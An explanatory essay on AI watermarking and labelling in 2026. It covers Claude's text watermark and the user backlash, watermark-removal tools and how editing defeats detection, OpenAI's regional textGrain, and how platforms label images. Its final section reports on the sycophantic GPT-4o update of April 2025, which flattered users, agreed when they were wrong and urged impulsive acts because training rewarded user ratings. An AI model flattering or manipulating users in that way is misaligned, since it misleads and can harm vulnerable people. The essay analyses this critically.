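One of the four, Arturo Villarroya, works in public policy and had paid for Claude Max, a plan that starts at $100 a month. He used Claude mostly for programming, and also for research and revision. A Chinese account of the interviews, 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), reports that he worried the watermark might remain in text he had written himself, even if Claude only translated it, checked the spelling or corrected the citations, and that this might cause trouble in a university or workplace with strict rules on AI. He was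 moving to the programming tool Cursor and to xAI's Grok.

Some users objected to the watermark for less sympathetic reasons. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* highlights users who admitted they didn't want clients or teachers expecting human work to find out that AI had done it. On X, someone from outside the EU asked why work from a paid subscription should carry a mark at all.

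Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no increase in cancellations since the announcement. This is the company's own account and covers only a few days, but if it is true, it rules out even a fairly small loss of subscribers to the watermark in that time. For example, if 3% of subscribers normally cancel in a month (an invented figure), about 0.7% cancel in a week. Losing another 1% to the watermark that week would have more than doubled cancellations, and Anthropic would almost certainly have noticed.

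A few dozen extra cancellations would probably be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, and they would cost Anthropic very little. Losing a hundred subscribers on the $100-a-month plan would cost it $120,000 a year, while the maximum fine for failing to mark text is at least €15 million.

Cancellations don't show every loss a company fears. A user may keep a subscription but take sensitive work elsewhere. A business with an annual contract may need months to leave, and Anthropic had 300,000 business customers by September 2025.

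### Why the August figures are a weak test

The people who cancelled had probably not received any marked text. Anthropic wrote on 14 August that "future Claude models" would carry the watermark, and named none that already did. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was advertising on its home page in June, had come out too early for the immediate duty. Several news reports still described the watermark as already in use, and 凤凰网 dated it to 2 August. Unless Anthropic had released a new model since that date or had already started watermarking text from the old ones, these customers were reacting to an announcement.

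In mid-August, users who worried about getting caught using Claude were in little danger, because Anthropic was still working out the details of its detector and a client or teacher had no way to test a text for Claude's watermark. These users might not leave until a school or employer first punishes someone because of the mark. Anthropic made its statement much too early to show whether they would.

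Gizmodo found that some people who announced their cancellations also cited an unrelated *Wall Street Journal* article about the family of Anthropic's chief executive. It added that users regularly claim on X to be leaving one AI company or another, so the cancellations might be a blip "or even less".

By September, users had more complaints about Claude. InternetUA's *Claude втрачає платних користувачів* (2026) puts the watermark first but also mentions usage limits, restrictions on outside agents such as OpenClaw, a slow voice mode and the lack of image, video and music generation. It reports that some paying users left but gives no number. *5 Reasons Why Users Ditch Claude* (Adorno, 2026) also offers several explanations. So even a clear fall in Claude's subscriptions that autumn would be hard to attribute to the watermark. In August, Subscription Insider had concluded that there was no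 evidence yet of material churn, and neither September article gives figures that could change that conclusion.

Switching to another chatbot was also a less reliable way to avoid watermarks than it seemed. Anthropic pointed out that other major developers had signed the same Code, and Gemini's text already carried a watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's did not. For about two months, then, Claude was close to the situation in OpenAI's 2023 survey, where nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a rival didn't. If Anthropic's statement is right, Claude lost nowhere near that share of its subscriptions in the first few days, but the statement didn't cover people who kept subscribing and used Claude less, whom the survey would have counted.

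Villarroya's own choice fits the first-mover explanation better than most of this evidence. He went to Grok, whose developer has not signed the Code. According to the headline of the 凤凰网 article, some Claude users were considering Chinese models, and Alibaba and DeepSeek haven't signed the Code either. These are only a few individuals, but they chose or considered the providers whose text was least certain to carry a watermark.

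### Objections from writers

A Daring Fireball post objects to the watermark whether or not anyone can detect it. The post calls the watermark an adulteration of the text because a secret key influences which words Claude writes.

Anthropic answers with an analogy to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a random place, instead of rolling a die. The game is no different for them, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the moves can later work out where the moves came from.

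When Claude could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", it uses a random number to pick one, with or without a watermark. The word is therefore chosen no more carefully in an unmarked reply than in a marked one, and a writer who cares which word is used has to choose it in both cases. Anthropic says its internal tests found that watermarking had no effect on content, creativity or readability, though it gives no figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts also rejected the claim that watermarks make AI writing worse.

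People who use Claude to edit or translate have a stronger complaint, because a watermark can't show who wrote the original. Villarroya was probably safe with his spelling checks, which leave nearly all the words his own, but right to worry about his translations, in which Claude chooses every word.

Bergmann (2026), writing for IBM in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, argues that the watermark is not the "scarlet letter" people fear, because the strength of the signal reflects how much Claude contributed to a passage. However, the signal only reflects Claude's contribution to the wording. If Claude translates a person's text, the translation can carry a strong watermark even though the ideas are the person's.

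Masnick thinks watermarks will mainly hurt people who use AI properly, because dishonest users can remove them and someone who honestly asked for help with language may never think to. This is a good argument against punishing anyone on the basis of a watermark alone. He also claims that the AI Act is aimed at a threat that never really materialised. That is harder to accept for schools and universities, because GPTZero often flagged the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied, which were for a programme that banned AI.

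CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, complains that watermarks flag some text wrongly and miss other text they should catch. These errors need different remedies, because a stronger watermark would catch more rewritten text but would also show up more often in human writing that Claude had polished.

### Removal tools

Within days, programmers released tools for removing Claude's watermark. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 19 August one of them had more than 14,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers share code and star projects they like. Many of the people who starred the tool may never have run it.

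The programmers don't show that their tools remove Claude's watermark. Anthropic had not released its detector, so they couldn't test their results on Claude's text. At best, they could practise on another model, using Google's published code and a key of their own. A tool that strips out hidden characters would not affect Claude's watermark, which doesn't use any.

Anthropic concedes that a rewrite that replaces every word removes the watermark, and suggests that one could then argue about whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable when a person rewrites an essay by hand, but much less convincing when another AI model does it in seconds.

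The tools may have helped Anthropic keep customers, since a subscriber who believes one works has less reason to cancel. CREATe suggests that Anthropic could suspend the account of someone who breaks the watermark, or sue for breach of contract, but doubts the company would want the bad publicity.

### OpenAI's regional watermark

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and says that views about its benefits and responsible uses are still developing. Over the following weeks, OpenAI would add the watermark to text from ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex for eligible EU users on free and paid plans, but it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch".

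textGrain is off by default in OpenAI's API, but developers anywhere in the world can turn it on for certain models. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI did not specify which models, or what makes ChatGPT or Codex text eligible. Someone in Paris therefore can't tell from the announcement whether a particular reply carries the watermark.

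| | Claude | ChatGPT and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2026 | 5 October 2026 |
| Where the mark applies | Worldwide | The EU |
| Developers using the API | Always on for supported models | Off unless they turn it on |
| Method | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| Who can use the text detector | Approved organisations, including schools, and some business customers | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

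OpenAI's approach shows that a company can limit a text watermark by region in its own apps, but it doesn't solve the problem of the Texan firm with the Spanish customer. OpenAI lets the firm choose whether to use the watermark, and says its customers can decide how the watermark fits their own transparency obligations. This gives developers more freedom than Anthropic does, but also more ways to make mistakes. A European business that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's API and never turns on the watermark will produce unmarked text, and may itself break the law.

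The regional limit weakens the idea that OpenAI held back only because it didn't want to go first. Gemini's text had carried a watermark since 2024, and by October Anthropic had committed to marking Claude's worldwide. OpenAI still left ChatGPT's text unmarked in the United States. This gives Americans who dislike watermarks a reason to prefer ChatGPT to Claude, which is what a company worried about losing users would want.

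OpenAI says a regional start gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". That is plausible for a new system that makes many errors, and companies often introduce products in one region at a time. The explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI had given a date for extending the watermark or a test result that would lead it to do so. OpenAI did not limit its earlier marking of DALL·E 3 images to Europe, even though those marks were also easy to remove.

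Only some of ChatGPT's users are in the EU, and those users can't avoid watermarks by switching to Claude or Gemini. OpenAI therefore accepted very little risk of losing users, and only after the law had set a deadline. Anthropic accepted more risk, but it had less choice if it really lacked a way to limit the watermark by region. We can't infer from either decision what the company would have done without Article 50.

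### How often OpenAI's detector finds the mark

OpenAI tested textGrain with a detector that was meant to flag 1% of unmarked passages. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of marked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has fewer words to choose from.

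Detection improves with length about as much as the theory predicts. On the normal curve, a 1% false positive rate requires a threshold about 2.33 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. If the detector catches 80% of marked passages, their average score is about 0.84 above the threshold, or 3.17. Doubling the length should multiply that average score by √2, to about 4.48, and raise the detection rate to about 98%. The actual rate is 95%, perhaps because some passages offer few choices however long they are.

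Editing reduces detection far more. Detection fell to 17% after changes to a quarter of the words, according to the headline of Rijo's article. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that their watermark could survive changes to a fifth of a 1,000-token text, but their example started with a very strong mark, and each token choice depended on only the one token before it.

Aaronson's rule and SynthID-Text use the four preceding tokens. If textGrain does something similar, a token still counts as evidence only when it and its four neighbours are all unchanged. With a quarter of the tokens changed at random, the chance of that is

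0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24.

Changing a quarter of the words can therefore remove about three-quarters of the signal. The average score for the 200-token passages would fall from 3.17 to about 0.75, well below the threshold.

The 17% figure is not a general detection rate for essays that students have edited, because detection depends on the length of the text and where the edits are. The headline doesn't give the length of the passages, and a longer text would keep more of its signal after the same proportion of edits. Rewriting only the first quarter of an essay destroys about a quarter of the signal, whereas replacing every fourth word leaves no run of five tokens intact.

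When cheating students edit their AI essays, the remaining flags also become less reliable. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, as in the example for OpenAI's classifier, about one flag in twelve is wrong at a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. If editing lowers the detection rate to 17%, more than a third of flags are wrong, even though the number of honest students flagged stays the same.

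The published figures are a very good reason not to use the detector on 150-word answers. Longer essays allow a stricter threshold, so the figures are a poor basis for ruling out all school use.

OpenAI also says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but it gave no figures for that comparison. It plans to release the technology as open source. Outsiders could then repeat the tests with their own keys, as they already can with Google's method.

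### Why both companies restrict their detectors

Anyone can use Anthropic's free page to read the Content Credentials in files from Claude, and OpenAI's public tool to check images and audio. Both companies restrict access to their text detectors.

OpenAI decides case by case which researchers and expert organisations may use its detector. Its stated reason for limiting access is "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Customer privacy is not an obvious reason, because the tool only reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and doesn't reveal the user or the conversation.

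Anthropic has explained less. In August it was planning a free API that would let users and third parties check text, according to 凤凰网. By December the detector was in what Anthropic calls a private preview, open to applications from regulators, police forces, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. Anthropic says this is consistent with its commitments under the Code. Some business customers can also get access to check their own Claude text, which is more than Google offered the game developer who couldn't test Gemini's output.

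A company that feared false accusations would be most reluctant to give the detector to people who punish others. But Anthropic's list includes schools and the police, though Anthropic has little choice about schools under the Code.

As with Gemini, the restrictions protect innocent people and also give users less reason to leave, so a company with either motive could adopt them. How the companies respond as the detectors improve could indicate which motive matters more. A company worried mainly about errors could open its detector for long texts first, with a strict threshold and a limit on repeated queries. Neither company had done so by early December.

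Critics object that the public gets very little from marks it can't check. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", since a provider can meet the letter of the law while the person looking at the content learns nothing. Scott Aaronson, who designed OpenAI's original watermark, told EUobserver that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). Aaronson had warned of the risks of publishing the key, but a public website that limits queries could keep the key secret and slow down anyone who edits a text by trial and error to remove the mark.

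Public access would not be enough, because each company uses its own key. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that all offer the same open model, such as DeepSeek, and each mark its text with a different key. A reader would then need to consult a hundred detectors.

That would be worse than inconvenient. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the hundred flags a given human text is

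1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep the total false positive rate at 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.01%, so it would miss more marked text. Even three detectors with a 1% rate each would have a total of about 3%. The Code requires signatories to make their detectors easier to use together, and this arithmetic is a reason for them to agree on error rates as well.

### After the December deadline

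The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). *AI Act* (Jonniaux, 2026) overstates the rules in its headline, which says that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude will have to sign everything they produce. Code, very short outputs and grammar correction are exempt.

凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reports that common European standards for marks and detailed rules for making detectors work together were still in preparation when the deadline arrived. It also says that a Polish office, which began work on 28 October, is the first fully established national AI enforcement body in the EU. That office can inspect companies, fine them and order them to stop using a system, but judging ChatGPT and Claude is the job of the EU's AI Office.

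The other large developers' handling of text is less clear. Meta and Mistral promised a text watermark by signing the Code, but that doesn't show that their chatbots' replies carried one on 2 December. In August, InfoQ (2026) described Meta's marks only for images and other media.

xAI has the same legal duty as the others but made no such promise. Timewell (2026), a company blog that last updated its explainer on 6 November, names Grok along with ChatGPT as slow to mark text. If Grok's text is still unmarked, people who dislike watermarks can do what Villarroya did in August, at least until the AI Office acts against xAI.

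## Image and video marks that often go unread

OpenAI began attaching signed metadata to DALL·E 3 images in early 2024, more than two and a half years before it watermarked any of ChatGPT's text. Google also marked images first. Images are easier to mark because software can slightly change the colours of thousands of pixels without anyone noticing, while a 200-word answer involves only a few hundred word choices. An image also comes in a file, which can hold signed metadata.

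A hidden mark on an image probably also harms most users less than one on text. A mark on a student's essay could get the student punished, but someone who generates a picture for a party invitation has little to lose if a guest learns that AI made it. Illustrators and advertisers may have more to lose.

### Hidden marks and visible marks

Companies have been much slower to add marks that people can see. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig of Maastricht University tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking rules applied. They asked each generator for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually Donald Trump in a McDonald's, then searched the files for metadata and known watermarks and read each company's documentation.

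The study counted 19 of the 50 generators (38%) as having adequate machine-readable marks. That count is generous, since five of the 19 marked only some of their images and six others used plain metadata that anyone can delete. Only four generators (8%) automatically put a visible label on the deepfake. Another five had a visible label that users could switch off or pay to remove.

Among the ten companies that ran their own models, eight added hidden marks and two added visible ones. Printing a logo in a corner is easier than embedding a watermark, so technical difficulty can't explain the difference. Rijsbosch and colleagues attribute it to the effect on users' experience. The paid plans that remove labels support this explanation, because companies can sell the removal only if customers dislike the labels. The pattern fits the user-loss explanation, but there are other possible reasons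 for it. Some of these companies blocked images of Trump entirely, which made a deepfake label less necessary, and large companies can use hidden marks to keep AI images out of their own training data.

Marks were rarer in products built on other companies' models. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs both supplied a watermark with some of their image models, but the researchers couldn't find it in the output of many apps that used those models. Only 11 of the 40 generators in this group added any hidden mark. A small app that rents a model gains little from marking, because it has no social network to moderate and doesn't train its own model.

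### How OpenAI came to use Google's watermark

OpenAI extended Content Credentials from DALL·E 3 to its later image generator and to Sora, its video generator. It also put visible watermarks on Sora's videos, which survive a screenshot but are visible to every viewer. Still images get a visible mark only if the user asks for one in the prompt.

On 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was adding Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. It extended the watermark to audio on 31 July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*, no major rival of Google had used SynthID in its output before.

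Neither company has explained what it gained commercially from the arrangement. One guess is that OpenAI got a watermark that Google had used on images since 2023, and Google moved closer to owning the industry's standard. Sharing the technique also reduces each company's risk of losing users to the other by adding a watermark first.

California's law requiring hidden marks on images, video and audio probably influenced the timing of OpenAI's audio announcement, which came two days before the requirement took effect on 2 August. But the law can't explain why OpenAI added metadata in 2024, well before any deadline.

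Video is less well protected. In September 2026, researchers made a clip with the sora-2 model through OpenAI's developer playground, and the file had Content Credentials but neither SynthID nor a visible mark. Removing the metadata would have left no mark that the researchers' tools could find, though one clip doesn't establish a policy.

### One picture from ChatGPT to the feed

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) included that clip among the 17 files they tested for *Drowning in AI Slop*. They asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image or video of a person walking down a street, uploaded the results to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and checked for labels 24 hours later.

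ChatGPT attached Content Credentials to the picture and embedded a SynthID watermark, but added no visible mark. This costs OpenAI little, and the person who asked for the picture sees no difference. Only other people who come across the picture later can benefit from the marks.

Metadata may be lost before a file is uploaded. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025), a journalist describes how saving an AI video on a laptop before posting it to another platform removed the metadata, as did cropping it. This helps people who want to deceive others, but honest users can also lose the metadata this way without knowing it was there.

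The researchers uploaded the ChatGPT picture with its marks intact. Instagram and X labelled it, but TikTok did not, even though TikTok lists C2PA metadata among the signals it uses. YouTube doesn't accept still images as posts of this kind.

When the researchers downloaded their posts, the platforms had stripped most of the metadata, but the signals that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools detect had survived. Removing metadata saves bandwidth and protects users whose photos record private details. A platform can read the metadata first and still show a label, but anyone who saves the picture and posts it elsewhere shares a file without its signed history. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files. This helps rival platforms more than it helps TikTok, which may be why the others don't do it consistently.

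### How often platforms show a label

The four platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads overall, or 61%. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a standard machine-readable signal, so most of the uploads that went unlabelled did have a mark. Indicator had run a similar test in March with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
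|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | about 33% | 59% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% |
| X | not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

The September percentages come from 17 uploads per platform, or eight for YouTube, and the two tests used different generators. Instagram's rise is still too large to be due to chance. Indicator reported that the first of these audits, in October 2025, found labels on only 169 of 516 posts, so platforms have clearly improved. It is harder to say how much of the improvement is due to the new laws. YouTube, for example, introduced automatic detection in May, before the EU and California rules applied.

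Some of the failures in March came from incompatible metadata. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta recorded AI use in ordinary photo metadata, which LinkedIn didn't read, while Google and OpenAI used different versions of C2PA. Pinterest could read OpenAI's version but not Google's. IPTC recommends that AI companies record AI use in both formats, which would take little effort. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, said that platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA and "simply need the will to prioritize it". He has an interest in promoting a standard, but LinkedIn labelled everything from Google and OpenAI in the same test, so reading their marks was clearly possible.

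Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped develop C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read the marks and use the data internally without displaying it. Such a platform can sort or demote AI images without telling users which images are marked as AI-generated.

These tests all used files from people who wanted the platforms to find the marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 ordinary posts, which they found with search words such as "war" and "politician". They judged 43 to be deepfakes, and 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 48%. People who post deepfakes may remove the marks or choose tools that don't add any, and in either case it wouldn't help if platforms got better at reading marks.

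Advertisers disclose far less. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, describes a study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble AI, which ran the study, sells detection software, so it has an interest in finding a problem. But even if half of its flags were wrong, only about one AI ad in 850 would have carried a disclosure.

People can also miss a label that is present. Only 60% of Instagram's labels in the September audit's larger sample were visible without opening the post's description. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports over a trillion views of its "AI info" label on Instagram in 29 days of October 2024, and over 60 million clicks or other actions, or roughly one action for every 17,000 views. Meta counts a view whenever the label appears on a screen, so the view count is a poor measure of how many people read it.

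### What a label costs

People say they want AI content labelled, but they tend to like labelled posts less. In an Ipsos survey across 30 countries, 79% agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform made disclosure mandatory. The data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, as Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* notes, and disclosure was associated with 7% to 8% fewer likes.

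The disclosed posts in that comparison may simply have been worse. Experiments can rule this out by showing people the same post with and without a label. Experiments by Carney and colleagues also found less engagement with labelled posts, as did experiments at Copenhagen Business School. Sørensen reports that the effect in the Copenhagen experiments was strongest for posts that appeal to the emotions.

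Other experiments found smaller effects or none. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research in which labels that only stated a post's AI origin barely changed people's intention to engage with it. In a survey experiment on a representative sample of British adults, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made text about a policy seem less accurate and less interesting, but didn't change support for the policy. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) tested basic, moderate and very detailed labels on 105 people and found no difference in engagement. That result is useful to a platform that has already decided to label, but it doesn't show that labeling has no effect on engagement, because the study only compared labels with each other.

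Labels hurt the creator more than the platform. If one post in ten carries a label and each labelled post loses 7% of its likes, the platform's total falls by 0.7%, or by less if people like other posts instead. A creator who posts only AI images loses the full 7%. Platforms may therefore have less to fear from labels than the TikTok figure suggests, unless creators leave because of the lost likes.

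Requiring every creator to disclose AI use would not remove the disadvantage of disclosing it. *Unspectacular Feed* also describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The first-mover explanation does not fit this evidence well. A creator whose rivals must also disclose is at less of a disadvantage against other AI users, but people who don't use AI still have an advantage.

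Partial labelling can also mislead viewers. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed people in Germany Instagram-style posts and found that labels on some images made the unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic, an effect about a fifth the size of the label's direct effect. If each labelled AI image loses one point of credibility and each unlabelled one gains 0.2, then on a platform that labels a third of its AI images, the gains cancel 40% of the losses. On a platform that labels fewer than one in six, AI images become more believable on average than they would be with no labels. The real threshold may be lower, because the gain probably shrinks when people see few labels, but Instagram's labelling rate of 14% in March was uncomfortably close to it.

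### Wrong labels

In May 2024 Meta began putting "Made with AI" on posts whose metadata recorded the use of AI tools. Photographers were furious because some Photoshop tools triggered the label even when AI had touched 1% or less of a picture, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). Meta changed the wording in July, but it still gave retouched photos the same label as fully generated images, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024).

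The metadata was accurate, since the photographers had used a tool with AI in it. Meta made the mistake when it reduced a detailed record to three words. OpenAI's argument that signed metadata produces no false positives therefore holds for the signature but not for the label a platform puts on the post.

Automatic detection produces false positives. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) says that platforms have wrongly flagged many creators who pride themselves on not using AI. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* describes a sensible compromise in which creators can remove a label added by automatic detection, but not one based on C2PA metadata showing that a video is fully AI-generated or on the use of YouTube's own AI tools. YouTube also says that a label alone doesn't affect recommendations or earnings.

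Meta used to require labels on realistic AI video and audio but not on images, according to its help page. On 2 December 2026 it announced that realistic AI images need them too, and that it would limit the reach of unlabelled AI content it detects. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce this well. Suppose a label reduces a creator's likes by 7% and limited reach reduces them by half (the second figure is invented). Labelling then earns more likes on average if Meta catches more than one in seven unlabelled posts. Instagram's detection in September exceeded that rate when creators left the marks in place, but nobody outside Meta knows the rate when creators remove them.

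Creators benefit less from disclosing AI use on platforms that demote content for being AI-generated. Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed in August, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. Creators there have a strong reason to prefer a generator whose marks are easily lost, so a company whose generator marks videos well may lose them as customers.

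### Why one detector can't read every mark

A viewer who sees no label can upload the picture to a detector, but has to guess which company's detector to use, and even the right one may fail. Indicator reports that when it and WITNESS ran 243 tests in August 2026 on the public detectors they could find, only one detector recognised every image from its own company's generator.

The EBU (2026), an alliance of public broadcasters, describes similar weaknesses. Reuters found in July that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. EBU journalists photographed a screen showing a Google AI image, and Google's detector failed to recognise the photo.

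Companies that use the same watermark don't always detect it in each other's pictures. In the September test, Gemini found SynthID in the pictures from ChatGPT and Runway as well as its own. OpenAI's tool recognised the ChatGPT picture but not the Gemini one, because it reports only marks that OpenAI issued. Someone who checks a Gemini picture with OpenAI's tool learns that OpenAI probably didn't make it, and could easily conclude that it wasn't made by AI.

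Other companies use different marks. Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's detector covers only tools from its parent company, ByteDance. Files from the video generator Kling AI carried an "AIGC" field in their metadata, and the public Content Credentials checker returned an error when the researchers ran the files through it.

A single website could send a picture to every company's detector and collect the results. OpenAI has offered an API for checking files since July, but Google's ban on automated bulk checks is an obstacle. The detectors' false positives would also add up, as they would for text.

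Nvidia's new video detector avoids the problem by looking for statistical traces of AI generation instead of a mark, so it should work on videos from many companies. The EBU got mixed results from the demo. The full version is for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators, and the public can use only the demo.

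## ChatGPT's balance between user engagement and protection

OpenAI has also had to decide how far to protect users from ChatGPT. Since 2025 it has added break reminders, passed some conversations with distressed people to other models, and made the chatbot less agreeable, though people who need these protections may not want them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was its default model. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them even when they were wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

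The company traced the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked helpful on their own, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

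An example with invented scores shows how training can favor flattery without anyone intending it. A user asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply wins by 6.6 to 6.4. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation from the week the company withdrew the update, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

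The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update. A week later, it said this had been "the wrong call".

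*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

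Users began mocking the update as soon as it came out. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. That night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. This quick reversal is weak evidence that OpenAI would give up engagement for safety, because its most vocal users hated the update.

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also called "too sycophant-y". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI didn't release a less validating default model until GPT-5 in August.

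### How an A/B test can favour flattery

An A/B test gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The test was unlikely to expose the fault in training because it relied on much the same evidence, including the kind of user ratings that had pushed the model towards flattery.

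OpenAI had also narrowed the candidates to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety before it tested them on users. If these finalists were about equally capable, much of the remaining difference between them was probably tone, and the user test would mostly have measured which tone people liked best.

Such a test can measure a small gain in popularity very accurately and still miss serious harm to a few people. Suppose 100,000 people use each version, and 60% of the plain version's users return the next day, compared with 61% of the flattering version's. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tests, so the company can be confident that the flattering version brings more people back.

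Suppose that 70 people in the plain group show signs of psychosis or mania, as the weekly rate OpenAI later published would predict, and that flattery raises the number to 84. Chance would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten, so even a company that counted these cases might dismiss it, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. The return rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point if all 84 people stopped using ChatGPT, and it would rise if they came back every day to discuss their delusions.

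After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That helps if people tire of flattery, as many did within a weekend, but less if someone has come to depend on the chatbot, because that person may stay satisfied and loyal for months.

The company had relied on users' preferences well before April. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by ziyunli, reported that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on millions of comparisons in which users picked the better of two replies. Early versions trained heavily this way did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe. Another *Journal* article, carried by the Greek newspaper *To Vima*, reported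 that people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

### Growth targets and OpenAI's reply

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the *Times* that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot, and that this was controversial among staff. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

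OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is partly right, because a student who gets good help with algebra returns, but so does a person who can no longer get through an evening without the chatbot. A company that uses the return rate as a goal would count both as successes, so it needs a separate measure of dependence.

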